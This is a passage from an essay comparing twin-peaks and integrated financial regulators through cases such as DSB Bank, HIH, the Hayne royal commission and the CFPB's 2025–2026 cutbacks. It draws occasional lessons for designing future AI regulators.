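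The Office of Thrift Supervision depended even more on the largest firm it supervised. Washington Mutual, a mortgage lender with about $300 billion in assets, supplied 12 to 15 per cent of the agency's revenue. A Senate investigation found that examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the firm over five years, but the agency rarely forced the firm to fix them. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008 in the largest bank failure in American history.

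Competing mandates explain this case poorly. If the agency had sacrificed borrowers to keep its institutions sound, Washington Mutual should at least have been sound. An agency that is afraid to upset the firm that pays it is likely to do both jobs badly. The FSA also relied on fees from the firms it regulated, but a British bank could not move to a rival British regulator, so this fear explains the American failure much better than the British one.

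Congress nevertheless responded in 2010 by giving most consumer protection in lending to a new bureau. This addressed the possibility that a bank regulator might put banks' soundness ahead of protecting consumers. It also gave lenders less reason to switch charters, because the largest banks would have the same consumer regulator whichever charter they chose.

### What comparisons between countries can show

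A few cases like these cannot show whether joint regulators do worse in general, so economists have compared large numbers of countries.

*Is One Watchdog Better Than Three?* (2006), by Martin Čihák and Richard Podpiera, used International Monetary Fund and World Bank assessments of how well countries followed international standards for supervising banks, insurers and securities markets. Countries with a fully integrated regulator scored higher on insurance and securities, and their supervision was more consistent across the three industries. This remained true after the study adjusted for these countries tending to be richer. Integration did not lead to significantly fewer staff, which weakens the argument that it saves money.

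These scores reflect what assessors thought of a country's supervision before the crisis tested it. A regulator with impressive rules and procedures can still fail to notice that a bank is in danger. In April 2007 Britain's National Audit Office published a review of the FSA that led a Treasury minister to call the FSA a world leader in a number of areas. Less than five months later, depositors were queuing to withdraw their money from Northern Rock.

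In *The Economic Crisis: Did Financial Supervision Matter?* (2011), Donato Masciandaro, Rosaria Vega Pansini and Marc Quintyn compared how well economic growth held up in around a hundred countries during the 2008 crisis, a measure that is harder to distort. On average, growth held up less well in countries that had concentrated supervision in fewer agencies.

This seems to favour separation, but in the same study, countries whose supervisors were more independent and accountable also did worse. Accountability is unlikely to cause recessions. A likelier explanation is that both integration and these other reforms were popular in countries with large or fast-growing financial industries, which had the most to lose when lending collapsed. Britain, Iceland and Latvia all had integrated regulators and enormous credit booms.

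Both studies mainly measure whether one agency supervises banks, insurers and securities firms, which is not quite the same as whether a single agency has both mandates. A twin-peaks country also merges these industries under its prudential regulator, so it partly resembles countries with one agency and partly those with several.

Turner compared a handful of countries in 2009 and found no clear relationship between their regulatory structure and how they had fared. His examples of success were Canada, whose prudential regulator was outside the central bank, and Spain, whose central bank supervised the banks. But in 2012 Spain needed European loans to rescue its banks, so how well a structure seems to have worked can depend heavily on when it is judged.

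The Financial Stability Institute, a body that trains and advises financial supervisors, surveyed about 80 countries and territories in 2018. Around half still had separate supervisors for different industries, and most had kept the same basic structure since the crisis. Only a small minority used twin peaks, so there are few examples to study. The survey did not measure which structure worked best.

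Timing weakens these comparisons further, because governments tend to reorganise regulators after a disaster. Suppose a country has a 4 per cent chance of a banking crisis in any year, and reorganising its regulators makes no difference. It would still have a 66 per cent chance of avoiding a crisis for the next ten years, so about two-thirds of such reforms would look like successes.

The FSA strengthened its supervision after the crisis while it still held both mandates. Between October 2008 and June 2011 it increased its RBS team from seven people to 23, and it also hired more specialists and questioned banks' strategies more aggressively. If British banks became safer after the split in 2013, these changes and stricter capital rules deserve part of the credit, and it is hard to say how much. But the FSA made these changes while memories of the crisis were fresh. Turner argued for a separate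 prudential regulator because it would stay alert after everyone else had relaxed, and it takes a long period of calm to test that.

### American agencies with several purposes

Comparing agencies within one country avoids some of these problems, because the agencies share a government and a legal system. In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), the American public policy scholar Christopher Carrigan compared US regulators using White House budget office ratings of federal programmes under George W. Bush. He found that regulators with other major duties tended to perform worse than those that mainly regulated.

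This partly supports separation, although programmes scored higher for having clear goals and measurable results. An agency with several purposes might score badly because its goals are harder to write down, even if it does useful work. The agencies Carrigan studied also combined regulation with other work, such as collecting revenue or providing services, whereas the FSA's two jobs were both regulation and had more in common.

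Carrigan also studied the Minerals Management Service, which collected royalties from oil companies and regulated the safety of their offshore drilling. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing eleven workers and causing a vast oil spill, critics said the agency had gone easy on safety to protect the government's income, and the Obama administration broke it up. Carrigan found this explanation too simple, because the staff who collected royalties and those who oversaw drilling already worked in largely separate parts of the agency. Presidents and Congress had also long pushed for more offshore oil, and a separate safety regulator would have faced the same pressure. He also argues that combining jobs can be worthwhile when they depend on each other, because separate agencies would have to co-ordinate work that a single agency could do itself.

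## Do two regulators leave gaps between them?

Critics of twin peaks expect the two agencies to miss problems because each may know only half of what is going wrong at a firm, or may assume that the other will deal with it. The Netherlands and Australia have both had serious failures under twin peaks, and official inquiries have examined several of them closely enough to show who knew what and when. Some of the problems did arise from gaps between the agencies, but more often one regulator knew enough to act and did not.

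### DSB Bank

DSB Bank grew out of loan-broking businesses owned by Dirk Scheringa, a Dutch entrepreneur. It offered loans at competitive rates and made most of its money from insurance sold with the loans. The policies resembled the payment protection insurance that British banks were mis-selling at the time, and customers paid many years' premiums upfront. The conduct regulator, the Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM), noted that DSB took commissions of 50 to 70 per cent. The prudential regulator was the central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB).

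DSB went bankrupt on 19 October 2009. The finance minister appointed an independent committee chaired by the law professor Michiel Scheltema. Its report (Commissie van Onderzoek DSB Bank, 2010) reconstructs the regulators' dealings with each other almost meeting by meeting.

In September 2005 DNB told the AFM that DSB had applied for a new banking licence, and asked whether it wanted to see the papers. The AFM declined because it had no formal part in the decision. On 6 October it told DNB that it knew of nothing against the proposed directors, although in May it had reported several DSB companies to prosecutors over their loan advertising, and Scheringa was a director of those companies. The AFM blamed a procedural error and corrected its answer in late November. DNB's integrity specialists then advised against Scheringa and a fellow director, but DNB accepted both men. DNB understood from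 a telephone call that the AFM agreed. The AFM officials concerned could not remember the call, and they had not known all the facts DNB was weighing.

This was clumsy, but DNB had the missing information before it granted the licence. The committee mainly criticised DNB for its own failure to act on weaknesses it could see in the application. Scheringa chaired the management board, indirectly owned all the shares and could dismiss the directors who were supposed to restrain him, yet he had no experience of banking. The committee concluded that DNB should have insisted on fundamental changes before granting a licence.

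The boundary between the two regulators was partly responsible for the next case. Early in 2006 DNB, the prudential regulator, found that the bank DSB had inadequate safeguards against lending people too much and judged its sales staff purely on the number of sales. DNB also estimated that as many as 90 per cent of DSB's loans came with extra insurance. It saw that these practices could threaten the bank, because overstretched borrowers default and stricter consumer rules would destroy its main source of income. But DSB was selling its loans on to investors, which made it hard for DNB to object on prudential grounds. DNB passed its findings to the AFM, the conduct regulator, and left it to deal with the treatment of customers.

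The AFM had known about the insurance since 2002 and had warned the public about it twice. A new law gave it much stronger powers in 2006 but exempted this type of insurance from the rules on advice. The AFM asked the finance ministry to end the exemption in mid-2007, and it ended a year later. So for two and a half years the AFM could not punish bad advice about the product, while the regulator with power over the bank treated the product as the AFM's responsibility. A single regulator would have faced the same exemption but could have used its prudential powers to demand a safer source of income, although Britain's experience with payment protection insurance suggests it might not have.

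The AFM also lost time through its own choices. It found that DSB was advertising lower interest rates than the bank typically charged, but held back because it wanted to investigate the whole market first. DSB failed before the AFM acted. The committee thought the AFM should deal with obvious offenders at once and survey their competitors afterwards.

DNB mostly monitored the bank's capital and cash well, with one large exception. Scheringa's holding company, which also included his sports and museum ventures, kept drawing money from the bank. When DNB refused to let the bank buy some loan brokers because the purchase would strain its capital, the holding company bought them with money it borrowed from the bank. The committee said DNB should have confronted this much earlier.

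### Sharing facts but not conclusions

In September 2007 DNB placed DSB under closer supervision, and from then on it was in regular contact with the AFM. In July 2008 the two regulators sent the bank a joint letter about the way it was run. DNB was fairly satisfied with the reply, but the AFM found it vague and expected no real change for years. DNB decided not to push much harder because the bank was meeting its ratios. DSB's capital ratio was steady at 11 to 12 per cent, and it had about €1.4 billion in liquid funds.

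By December 2008 both regulators wanted Scheringa to leave, but they doubted they had the evidence to dismiss him. They agreed to keep pressing him until he left voluntarily.

Both agencies had the facts, so more information-sharing would not have helped. The AFM's judgement was better, but the AFM had no power to change the bank's board. It could have sent DNB a formal recommendation to do so, and the Scheltema committee thought it should have pressed DNB harder. A single agency would have had the same argument between two of its divisions. Its head might have sided with the conduct staff, or might have found the ratios reassuring, as DNB did.

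DNB's caution went well beyond this disagreement. After one supposedly stern warning, Scheringa thought he had taken part in a friendly exchange of views. DNB later dropped a threat of formal measures because DSB said it found the threat offensive. According to an internal DNB note, one drawback of taking action was that it might reveal earlier carelessness over matters such as the licence. DNB did not use its formal enforcement powers against the bank until the final crisis. The AFM, by contrast, fined DSB six times and reported it to prosecutors twice, its chairman told a hearing of the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer, *Onderzoek DSB Bank*, 2010).

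One failure fits the critics' prediction closely. DSB was taking subordinated deposits from ordinary savers. These paid more interest than normal deposits, but if the bank failed, holders would be repaid only after other creditors. DNB knew the bank was in trouble but never asked the AFM, which oversaw what the bank told savers, to check the information about these deposits. The AFM knew that DNB had stepped up its supervision of the bank, but did not look into the deposits until autumn 2008, when it found the description of their risks inadequate. The committee said the two regulators shared responsibility. An AI equivalent would be a systemic AI regulator that knew a model's safeguards were failing and did not tell the consumer AI regulator that was checking the developer's claims to its users.

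The mis-selling that DNB had left to the AFM became a threat to DSB's survival. On 1 October 2009 Pieter Lakeman, who represented aggrieved borrowers, called on savers to withdraw their money, and many did. The big Dutch banks considered a rescue, but one obstacle was that nobody knew how much DSB would owe the customers it had mistreated. That summer its managers had thought it would be about €1 million. Soon afterwards their estimates approached €100 million, and the other banks feared far more.

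The committee concluded that, after a laborious start, the two regulators, the AFM and DNB, had co-operated as well as anyone could require. They shared information and met regularly, although they were not "each other's greatest admirers". Scheltema told parliament that the case gave no reason to doubt the twin-peaks model. But he thought each regulator was sometimes too quick to look to the other when something went wrong, and that they rarely sat down to analyse a problem together. The committee was much harsher about DNB on its own than about how the two worked together. DutchNews' *Central bank hammered in report into DSB bank's bankruptcy* (2010) reports that members of parliament demanded an overhaul of the central bank.

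The regulators then disagreed about Gerrit Zalm, a former finance minister who had been DSB's chief financial officer for part of its decline. The AFM judged that he had not done the job with enough care, while DNB found nothing wrong (DutchNews' *AFM report on Zalm too limited* (2010)). Tweede Kamer records show that members of parliament asked whether DNB had ignored the AFM's recommendation because it did not trust the AFM. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Onderzoek DSB Bank* (2010), the finance minister's response to the inquiry, identified the way the two agencies vetted directors as a bottleneck. According to another Tweede Kamer record, the government planned to change the law so that if either regulator doubted a director's integrity, its verdict would be decisive. This would stop a doubtful director from getting through because the more lenient regulator was in charge, but an honest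 director could lose a job over one agency's mistake.

### HIH and the 2008 crisis

Australia's new structure was less than three years old when HIH, the country's second-largest general insurer, collapsed in March 2001. Its shortfall was between A$3.6 billion and A$5.3 billion. A royal commission led by the judge Neville Owen reported in 2003 that HIH had for years set aside too little money for future claims. If an insurer expects to pay A$100 million in claims but records only A$80 million, it can report an extra A$20 million in profit and keep selling policies too cheaply until the claims arrive.

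Owen found that APRA, the prudential regulator, had missed many warning signs and been slow to act, although it had not caused the collapse. He wanted it to become more sceptical and, where necessary, more aggressive. Checking whether an insurer can pay its claims is a prudential regulator's core job, so the main supervisory failure lay inside APRA. The creation of twin peaks also contributed, because APRA was still merging staff and methods from its predecessors, and many experienced insurance supervisors had left when their work moved from Canberra to Sydney. A government could lose expertise in the same way if it built two AI regulators partly out of existing agencies, or if it merged those agencies into a single regulator.

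After HIH collapsed, the government replaced APRA's part-time board with full-time executives. APRA also began to score each firm on how likely it was to fail and how much damage its failure would do. Firms with higher scores were to face tougher supervision. Schmulow criticises this system for not formally assessing risks across a whole industry.

In 2008 no large Australian bank failed, and the government did not have to buy shares in any of them. Admirers of twin peaks often cite this result. APRA probably deserves some credit, because the shock of HIH had made it stricter and it applied international capital rules conservatively. But Australia had many other advantages:

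- The four largest banks earned good profits from lending at home, and government policy prevented them from merging with one another. They had little reason to buy the American mortgage bonds that ruined banks elsewhere.
- The central bank had plenty of room to help, and cut its interest rate from 7.25 per cent to 3 per cent in under a year.
- The government guaranteed deposits and much of the banks' borrowing, and spent heavily to support the economy.
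- China kept buying Australian iron ore and coal.

The Netherlands had twin-peaks regulation and had to rescue large banks, while Singapore did well with a single regulator. Schmulow (2015), in *The four methods of financial system regulation*, considers twin peaks the best structure but "no panacea", and thinks regulators' ability and willingness to do their job matter just as much. He says Singapore succeeded despite a "sub-optimal" structure. If he is right, a country's record in one crisis is weak evidence about its structure, because the outcome also depends on how good its regulators are.

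Australia's conduct record in the same crisis was much worse. Storm Financial, an advice firm in Queensland, had encouraged clients, many of them retired or close to it, to borrow against their homes to buy shares. It collapsed early in 2009 after the market fell. ASIC, the conduct regulator, was responsible for regulating the firm's advice, so this was not a case of two agencies each leaving the job to the other.

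### The Hayne royal commission

By late 2017 there had been so many scandals in Australian finance that a reluctant government appointed a royal commission under Kenneth Hayne, a retired High Court judge. The commission heard that banks and other firms had charged customers for financial advice they never gave. One adviser in the Commonwealth Bank's group kept charging a client for more than ten years after the client died. AMP, a large wealth manager, admitted that it had misled ASIC about such fees about 20 times. A telephone salesman had sold insurance to a man with Down's syndrome who plainly did not understand what he was buying. By the end of 2022, six large institutions had paid or offered about A$4.7 billion to more than 1.6 million customers for advice that was unsuitable or never given.

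Hayne mainly blamed greed, but he also severely criticised the regulators. He wrote in his interim report of September 2018 that ASIC "rarely went to court" over misconduct and that APRA never did. ASIC preferred to negotiate. A bank would typically apologise, agree to repay customers over several years, and discuss the wording of the press release. In the ten years to June 2018, ASIC imposed less than A$1.3 million in penalties on the four major banks through infringement notices (its equivalent of on-the-spot fines), while the Commonwealth Bank alone was making more than A$9 billion a year.

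This is awkward for supporters of separation, because it shows that a separate conduct regulator can be as timid as a joint one. ASIC was not responsible for keeping banks solvent, so it could not claim that solvency concerns had distracted it. It still imposed fines that banks could easily afford, as Britain's joint regulator had done over payment protection insurance. Schmulow argued in 2017 that the failures under both Australian regulators came from a weak enforcement culture, not from confusion about their objectives, and Hayne's evidence largely supports him. Most of the regulatory failure occurred within ASIC.

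Hayne did find a problem at the boundary between APRA and ASIC, in superannuation, Australia's system of compulsory workplace retirement saving. A trustee company runs each fund on its members' behalf. APRA had most of the powers to enforce a trustee's duties, even when the trustee had overcharged its members. But APRA focused mainly on whether funds were financially sound and preferred to settle problems in private. ASIC was more interested in how trustees treated members, but lacked many of the necessary powers. Hayne proposed that APRA keep supervising funds' soundness and that ASIC enforce the duties whose breach directly harms members.

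His final report in February 2019 made 76 recommendations, including one to keep twin peaks. He wanted ASIC to begin each case by asking whether a court should decide the consequences. He also wanted a law requiring the two agencies to co-operate, to share as much information as practicable, and to notify each other of any suspected breach of a law that the other was responsible for enforcing. Parliament made this duty law in 2020 and gave ASIC a larger role in superannuation from January 2021. A new authority now reviews how well both regulators perform.

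In December 2018 APRA asked the Federal Court to disqualify five people at IOOF, a wealth manager, and it lost the case the following year. A regulator that has avoided court for years may lack the skills to win cases when it does litigate.

### One executive, two regulators

Hayne also recommended that APRA and ASIC jointly hold senior executives to account. Since 2018, APRA alone had administered an accountability regime for banks. In 2023 Parliament passed the Financial Accountability Regime to replace it. The new regime has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and superannuation trustees since March 2025.

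Each firm must name a responsible executive for each important part of its business, including risk management and customer compensation. The executive must act with honesty and care, deal openly with both regulators, and take reasonable steps to prevent damage to the firm's soundness and serious breaches of financial law. The firm must generally withhold at least 40 per cent of the executive's bonus for at least four years, and must cut it if the executive breaches these duties. APRA and ASIC share the power to disqualify executives.

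Suppose a bank's head of home loans pays brokers extra for arranging very large loans. Customers borrow more than they can afford, leaving the bank with loans that will go bad. Previously, APRA might have raised the bad loans with the bank while ASIC separately questioned the sales practices. Under the new regime, one named person answers to both agencies for both problems. This might have helped at DSB, where the AFM had well-founded doubts about Scheringa but only DNB could remove him.

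The regime is too new for anyone to know how well it works. Parliament chose not to fine executives directly for breaching their duties, so a rich executive close to retirement may have little to fear beyond a smaller bonus. When two regulators share a power, each may also wait for the other to use it. The AFM and DNB shared responsibility for the warnings on DSB's subordinated deposits, and for a long time neither acted.

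### A call to split ASIC

In July 2024 a Senate committee chaired by Andrew Bragg, an opposition senator, concluded that ASIC had comprehensively failed and recommended dividing it into a companies regulator and a financial conduct authority. ASIC oversees company directors, auditors, liquidators, stock markets, lenders and financial advisers, and the committee thought this was too much for one body.

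Most of these jobs date from the Wallis reforms. The committee's complaint resembles the usual one about integrated regulators, but here the neglect occurred within one of the two peaks. Splitting financial regulation in two does not guarantee that either half will be small enough to manage. A consumer AI regulator responsible for fraud, discrimination, privacy and chatbots might also have too much to manage.

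The government has not split ASIC into a companies regulator and a conduct authority. Doing so would have created another boundary. If an investment fund collapsed, the companies regulator might pursue its directors while the conduct authority pursued the advisers who recommended it, and each would need the other's evidence.

### Shield and First Guardian

Two such funds, Shield and First Guardian, were already collapsing. They failed in 2024 and 2025, and around 11,000 Australians lost a combined A$1.1 billion of retirement savings, according to Xinhua's *Australian government to strengthen consumer protection for retirement funds* (2026). The money passed through several parties before it reached the funds, and different regulators oversaw different steps.

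A marketing company, known as a lead generator, would contact someone about their retirement savings and refer them to a financial adviser. ASIC regulates advisers. The adviser would recommend moving the savings into a superannuation fund that let members choose from a range of investments, and then choosing Shield or First Guardian. APRA licenses the trustees who run superannuation funds and expects them to check the investments they offer, while ASIC polices how they treat members. Shield and First Guardian were managed investment schemes, which ASIC regulates and which do not have to meet APRA's prudential standards.

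ASIC banned one adviser for five years for telling clients to put most of their superannuation into the Shield fund. The advice implied that Shield had outperformed its rivals over a significant period, but the fund had only opened in May 2021 (International Adviser's *ASIC bans another MWL adviser for misleading clients*). It opened four months after ASIC took on its larger role in superannuation, so its collapse tests Hayne's new boundary as well as the old one.

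This is the closest Australian example of a failure between the two regulators. A trustee's records would show large sums moving into a new fund on the recommendation of a few advisers. Complaints to ASIC would show that strangers were pressing people to switch. Either might look innocent alone, but anyone who saw both should have been worried. The duty to share information was already in force, but it helps only if an official realises that the other agency would want to see a file.

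A single regulator would not necessarily have connected the two, and ASIC was already responsible for much of the case, including the advisers and both funds. Merging APRA and ASIC would not have solved the problem of the lead generators either, because Parliament had left them too much freedom under the law. Daniel Mulino, the minister for financial services, announced in August 2026 that the government would ban them from making unsolicited calls to sell retirement products. He also promised better access to safe advice.

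Macquarie, whose superannuation platform had offered Shield, agreed in 2025 to pay about A$321 million to its affected members, so some people have recovered much of what they put in. Others are still waiting for liquidators to sell the funds' assets, according to *What is being done?*, a guide for investors updated in October 2026. A law firm has brought a class action for 2,800 people with money in Shield (Neilson (2026), in *Class action targets Shield Master Fund collapse*). ASIC has sued the people who ran First Guardian, alleging that at least A$57 million went to entities linked to its former directors (Sellers (2026), in *First Guardian bosses sued as collapse adds to CSLR bill*).

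An industry levy funds the compensation scheme of last resort that the Hayne commission recommended. The government is considering whether to exclude lost investment earnings from the scheme's payments, and the consumer group CHOICE is campaigning against the change with *Tell the government to keep its promise to fairly compensate victims*. Someone who invested A$200,000 and would have had A$240,000 in an ordinary fund could receive A$40,000 less under the change.

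### Joining two regulators together

Countries with twin peaks have developed several tools to prevent problems that both regulators miss. The simplest is a duty to communicate. Australia's law requires each agency to share information and report suspected breaches. Dutch law already had similar requirements in DSB's time, such as asking for the other regulator's view before removing a director, and DNB and the AFM also had a written agreement on co-operation. These duties make it harder for an agency to keep a secret or act without warning, but they do much less to make it see that a fact matters or change its mind.

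Joint supervision is harder, because the regulators have to reach a conclusion together. DNB and the AFM attempted this in their letter to DSB, and the Financial Accountability Regime is another attempt. An agency can also use its own powers to reinforce the other's work. In 2018 APRA ordered the Commonwealth Bank to hold an extra A$1 billion of capital after an inquiry found it complacent about risks including customer complaints and compliance with the law. That made poor conduct expensive for the bank, which ASIC's small fines had never done. DNB could have responded similarly to DSB's dependence on insurance sales.

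Australia also has a standing committee, the Council of Financial Regulators, which brings together APRA, ASIC, the central bank and the Treasury. The central bank's governor chairs it. The council helps its members spot shared risks and prepare for a crisis, and officials who meet every quarter will find it easier to contact each other when one comes. But it cannot give its members orders. If ASIC and APRA disagreed about a bank, the council could only encourage them to compromise, and each would still decide how to use its own powers.

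Britain goes furthest in specifying which regulator prevails when the two disagree. The law requires the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to co-ordinate, and the head of each sits on a governing body of the other. The PRA can order the FCA not to take a particular action against a firm they both supervise, but only if it believes the action could threaten financial stability or make a firm fail in a way that would harm the financial system.

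Suppose the FCA wants a large bank to pay £4 billion in compensation within a month, but the bank can lose only £3 billion before it becomes insolvent. If the PRA fears that the bank's failure would spread to others, it can order the FCA to hold off, and might suggest payments over three years. The PRA normally has to publish such an order, and the Treasury lays it before Parliament, so voters can see that customers are waiting for compensation to protect financial stability. The FCA cannot give the PRA a similar order. The United States gave a council of regulators a veto over consumer rules for similar reasons.

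The PRA appears never to have used its veto. Perhaps the threat of a public order makes the two agencies settle their differences in private, or perhaps they rarely have serious conflicts. The veto does provide the arbiter that Michael Taylor wanted, but that arbiter is one of the two agencies in the dispute.

But a veto would not have helped at DSB, at HIH, or against the misconduct that Hayne uncovered, because in all three cases a regulator did too little. A veto can stop a regulator from going too far, but none of these tools lets one agency force the other to act.

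## What happened to the separate consumer regulator in the United States

No Australian government has tried to close the country's conduct regulator, despite criticism of it. The American equivalent, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), has been less secure. Congress created it in 2010, after bank regulators had done little to stop abusive mortgages. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director told its staff to stop work, and by July 2026 almost 40 per cent of them had left. A hostile government could do the same to a separate consumer AI regulator.

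### From toasters to a bureau

Elizabeth Warren, then a Harvard law professor, proposed the agency in a 2007 article. She observed that Americans could not buy a toaster with a one-in-five chance of setting fire to their house, but could easily get a mortgage that gave them a one-in-five chance of losing it. A federal commission already kept dangerous toasters off the market, and she wanted a similar one for mortgages, credit cards and other loans.

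The Treasury took up the idea after the financial crisis, hoping to give consumer protection "an independent seat at the table", according to *The CFPB* (Brown and Silberman, 2026). Silberman held senior posts at the bureau for nine years, so he is hardly neutral, but the article criticises how both parties managed the bureau.

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress put a single director in charge of the bureau instead of the commission Warren had proposed. The director would serve a five-year term, and the president could dismiss them only for a serious failing. The bureau would be part of the Federal Reserve System but would not take orders from it. Each year the director could draw up to 12 per cent of what the Federal Reserve had spent on its operations in 2009, adjusted for rising labour costs. Congress would not vote on the budget each year, so lobbyists could not simply ask a sympathetic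 committee to cut it.

The director writes the rules for most consumer lending. The bureau also examines banks with more than $10 billion in assets, along with mortgage, payday and private student lenders of any size. When a bank stays above $10 billion for four quarters in a row, the bureau takes over its consumer supervision from the prudential regulator. The prudential regulator still supervises that bank's soundness, and it supervises both soundness and consumer protection at smaller banks.

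### A veto that nobody has used

Congress also ranked financial stability above consumer protection. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary, has ten voting members, including the bureau's director. A member agency that thinks a new bureau rule is dangerous and cannot settle the matter with the bureau can petition the council within ten days of the rule's publication. Seven of the ten members can then set the rule aside, but only if they conclude it would endanger the banking system or the stability of the financial system.

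The council appears never to have done this. It came closest in 2017, when Keith Noreika, the acting head of the OCC, suggested that a rule letting customers join together to sue their banks might threaten the banks' safety, but he did not file a petition. Congress repealed the rule that autumn, after the vice president broke a tie in the Senate.

Congress can repeal a rule more easily than the council can block one, because it doesn't have to show that the rule is dangerous. In 2024 the bureau issued a rule capping many overdraft fees at $5, and estimated that it would save customers up to $5 billion a year. American banks made about $268 billion in profit that year, so the rule would have cost them less than 2 per cent of that profit. The council could not plausibly have called that a threat to the financial system, but Congress repealed the rule in 2025.

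The veto works in only one direction. The bureau cannot block a capital rule that makes mortgages more expensive, although its director can argue against the rule on the council. The veto is also narrower than the British one because it covers only rules. The council could not stop the bureau from suing a large bank for more than the bank could afford.

A similar veto for AI might let a systemic AI regulator block a consumer rule that forced developers to delete records needed to trace an attack. That seems a sensible precaution. But the American experience suggests that politicians would be a much greater threat to a consumer AI regulator than the systemic regulator would be.

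### The bureau's record

From 2013 to 2024 the bureau brought about 30 enforcement actions a year. One was a joint case with the OCC and the city of Los Angeles against Wells Fargo, whose staff had opened accounts for customers without their permission. By the bureau's count, its enforcement had won consumers roughly $20 billion by the end of 2024, well over twice what the bureau had cost to run. This total overstates the cash that reached people because it includes cancelled debts, some of which borrowers would probably never have paid.

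The bureau also forwards complaints to companies and tracks their replies. Brown and Silberman report that it forwarded more than 6 million in 2025 and that companies nearly always answered on time, though a timely answer may not be helpful. Computers route the vast majority of complaints without human review, and the numbers have become hard to interpret. Complaints about consumer reporting, such as mistakes in credit reports, grew by more than 4,200 per cent over the period examined in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a December 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Lenders' credit reporting probably did not worsen by that much. A consumer AI regulator could have similar trouble interpreting complaint numbers once people use AI agents to write their complaints.

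Banks warned that the bureau would make loans scarcer. The economists Andreas Fuster, Matthew Plosser and James Vickery tested this by comparing banks above and below the $10 billion line, before and after the bureau began work in 2011. They found no significant effect on total mortgage lending. But banks the bureau supervised made fewer government-insured loans, which mostly go to riskier borrowers, and more conventional loans. Some riskier borrowers may have had to seek loans elsewhere. The comparison measures only the effect of the bureau's examinations and enforcement, because its rules applied to banks on both sides of the line.

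### The critics' case

Mick Mulvaney, a Republican congressman who later ran the bureau as acting director, called its existence a joke "in a sick, sad kind of way". His main complaint, which many Republicans shared, was that a single official with guaranteed funding could regulate an entire industry and answer to almost nobody. In 2020 the Supreme Court accepted part of this argument in *Seila Law* and let the president dismiss the director at will. It upheld the bureau's funding in 2024.

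Brown and Silberman think the 2020 ruling made the bureau's policies swing more sharply between administrations. Under Rohit Chopra, President Biden's director, the bureau issued 16 "circulars" between 2022 and 2024 describing practices it considered illegal. These had no legal force, but a bank that ignored one risked a lawsuit. The bureau issued them without asking for public comment, which it must do before making a binding rule. It also sued individual firms over common industry practices that no rule or court had clearly forbidden. A firm that objected to an examiner's findings could appeal only to a committee of the bureau's own managers.

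The bureau had some excuse for avoiding formal rules. Trade associations challenged nearly every binding rule it made in those years, often in a Texas court known to favour industry. Judges blocked three of the rules, Congress overturned two, and the only one to survive in court was still on hold pending an appeal.

Lenders also pass some of their compliance costs on to customers. The two parties disagree sharply about the overall cost to consumers. In February 2026 Senate Democrats published a report on the cost of gutting the bureau, and eight days later the White House's economic advisers published one on what the bureau costs consumers. The Democrats put the cost of the cutbacks at up to $19 billion, according to Payments Dive, but about $5 billion of that came from the loss of the overdraft rule, which Congress could have repealed even if the bureau had been working normally.

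### 2025 and 2026

Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, became acting director of the CFPB on 31 January 2025 and halted enforcement three days later. On 7 February the president replaced him with Russell Vought, who also runs the White House budget office. Vought stopped examinations the next day and nearly all other work on 10 February. *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026), a review by the Federal Reserve OIG, the bureau's inspector general, reports that the orders interrupted 274 examinations and 80 investigations. In one two-week pay period, employees recorded 115,726 hours of paid leave, equivalent to about 1,447 full-time employees on leave for the whole period.

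Vought's officials also began to cancel almost all of the bureau's 525 contracts, including the one for its complaint database. From 11 to 27 February the system sent no complaints to companies. The staff who would have noticed had been ordered not to work, so they did not find out until 3 March.

Meanwhile the bureau had dismissed 182 recent hires and temporary staff, and its employees' union had sued. On 28 March a federal judge ordered the bureau to take them back and stop the closure. An appeals court then allowed layoffs if the bureau first assessed which employees it needed to carry out its legal duties. Six days later, the bureau sent layoff notices to more than 1,400 people under a plan that would have kept 207 of 1,623 employees and cut examination staff from 453 to 50. The judge blocked the plan the next day, doubting that the bureau's assessment, which three lawyers had carried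 out, was a proper one.

In July 2025 Congress cut the bureau's maximum funding from 12 per cent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 expenses to 6.5 per cent, or from about $823 million a year to about $446 million. Between January 2025 and January 2026 the bureau spent $483.9 million on pay and benefits, or about $447 million a year, which alone would have used up the new maximum. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *GAO Details CFPB Reorganization, Funding Cuts and Litigation* (2026) called the cut "a durable constraint", because it will limit the bureau's spending however the staffing lawsuits end.

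Vought said in October that he was keeping a few people on "while we close down the agency". The next month, government lawyers argued that the Federal Reserve was running at a loss and so had no earnings to fund the bureau with. A judge rejected this argument at the end of December, but the legal fight over the bureau's funding continued into 2026.

In March 2026 the bureau proposed a less drastic plan that would keep 556 employees. *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts* (Berry, 2026) reports that the appeals court left the 2025 injunction in place on 19 June. The court asked the trial judge to consider whether the new plan justified changing it. In July the bureau and the union agreed to pause that part of the case until the Senate confirms a new director or until 4 January 2027, whichever comes first. The president's nominee told senators he had an "open mind" about staffing,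 according to Law360's *Trump CFPB Pick Says He Has 'Open Mind' On Staffing Levels*. But Vought was unapologetic when he first testified to the House committee that oversees the bureau, 17 months after taking over, according to *Democrats preview tough oversight of CFPB post midterms* (Williams, 2026).

On 1 December GAO reported that the bureau had closed 83 per cent of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57 per cent of its enforcement cases. *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers* (Legum, Crosby and Sims, 2026), a very critical newsletter article, gives more figures from the report.

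| | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,748 (January 2025) | 1,069 (July 2026) | Legum and colleagues |
| New enforcement actions | about 29 a year | 1 (April 2025 to October 2026) | Legum and colleagues |
| Examinations | 200 completed in 2024 | 64 planned for 2026 | Federal Reserve OIG |
| Complaints received | 534,700 (January 2025) | 897,000 (June 2026) | Federal Reserve OIG |

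GAO puts the cuts in the March 2026 plan at 1,152 positions, or 67 per cent, while the inspector general puts them at 618 employees. GAO apparently counted from the workforce of early 2025, and the inspector general from the remaining staff in spring 2026. If so, nearly half of the cuts had already come from resignations and retirements while the courts were blocking layoffs.

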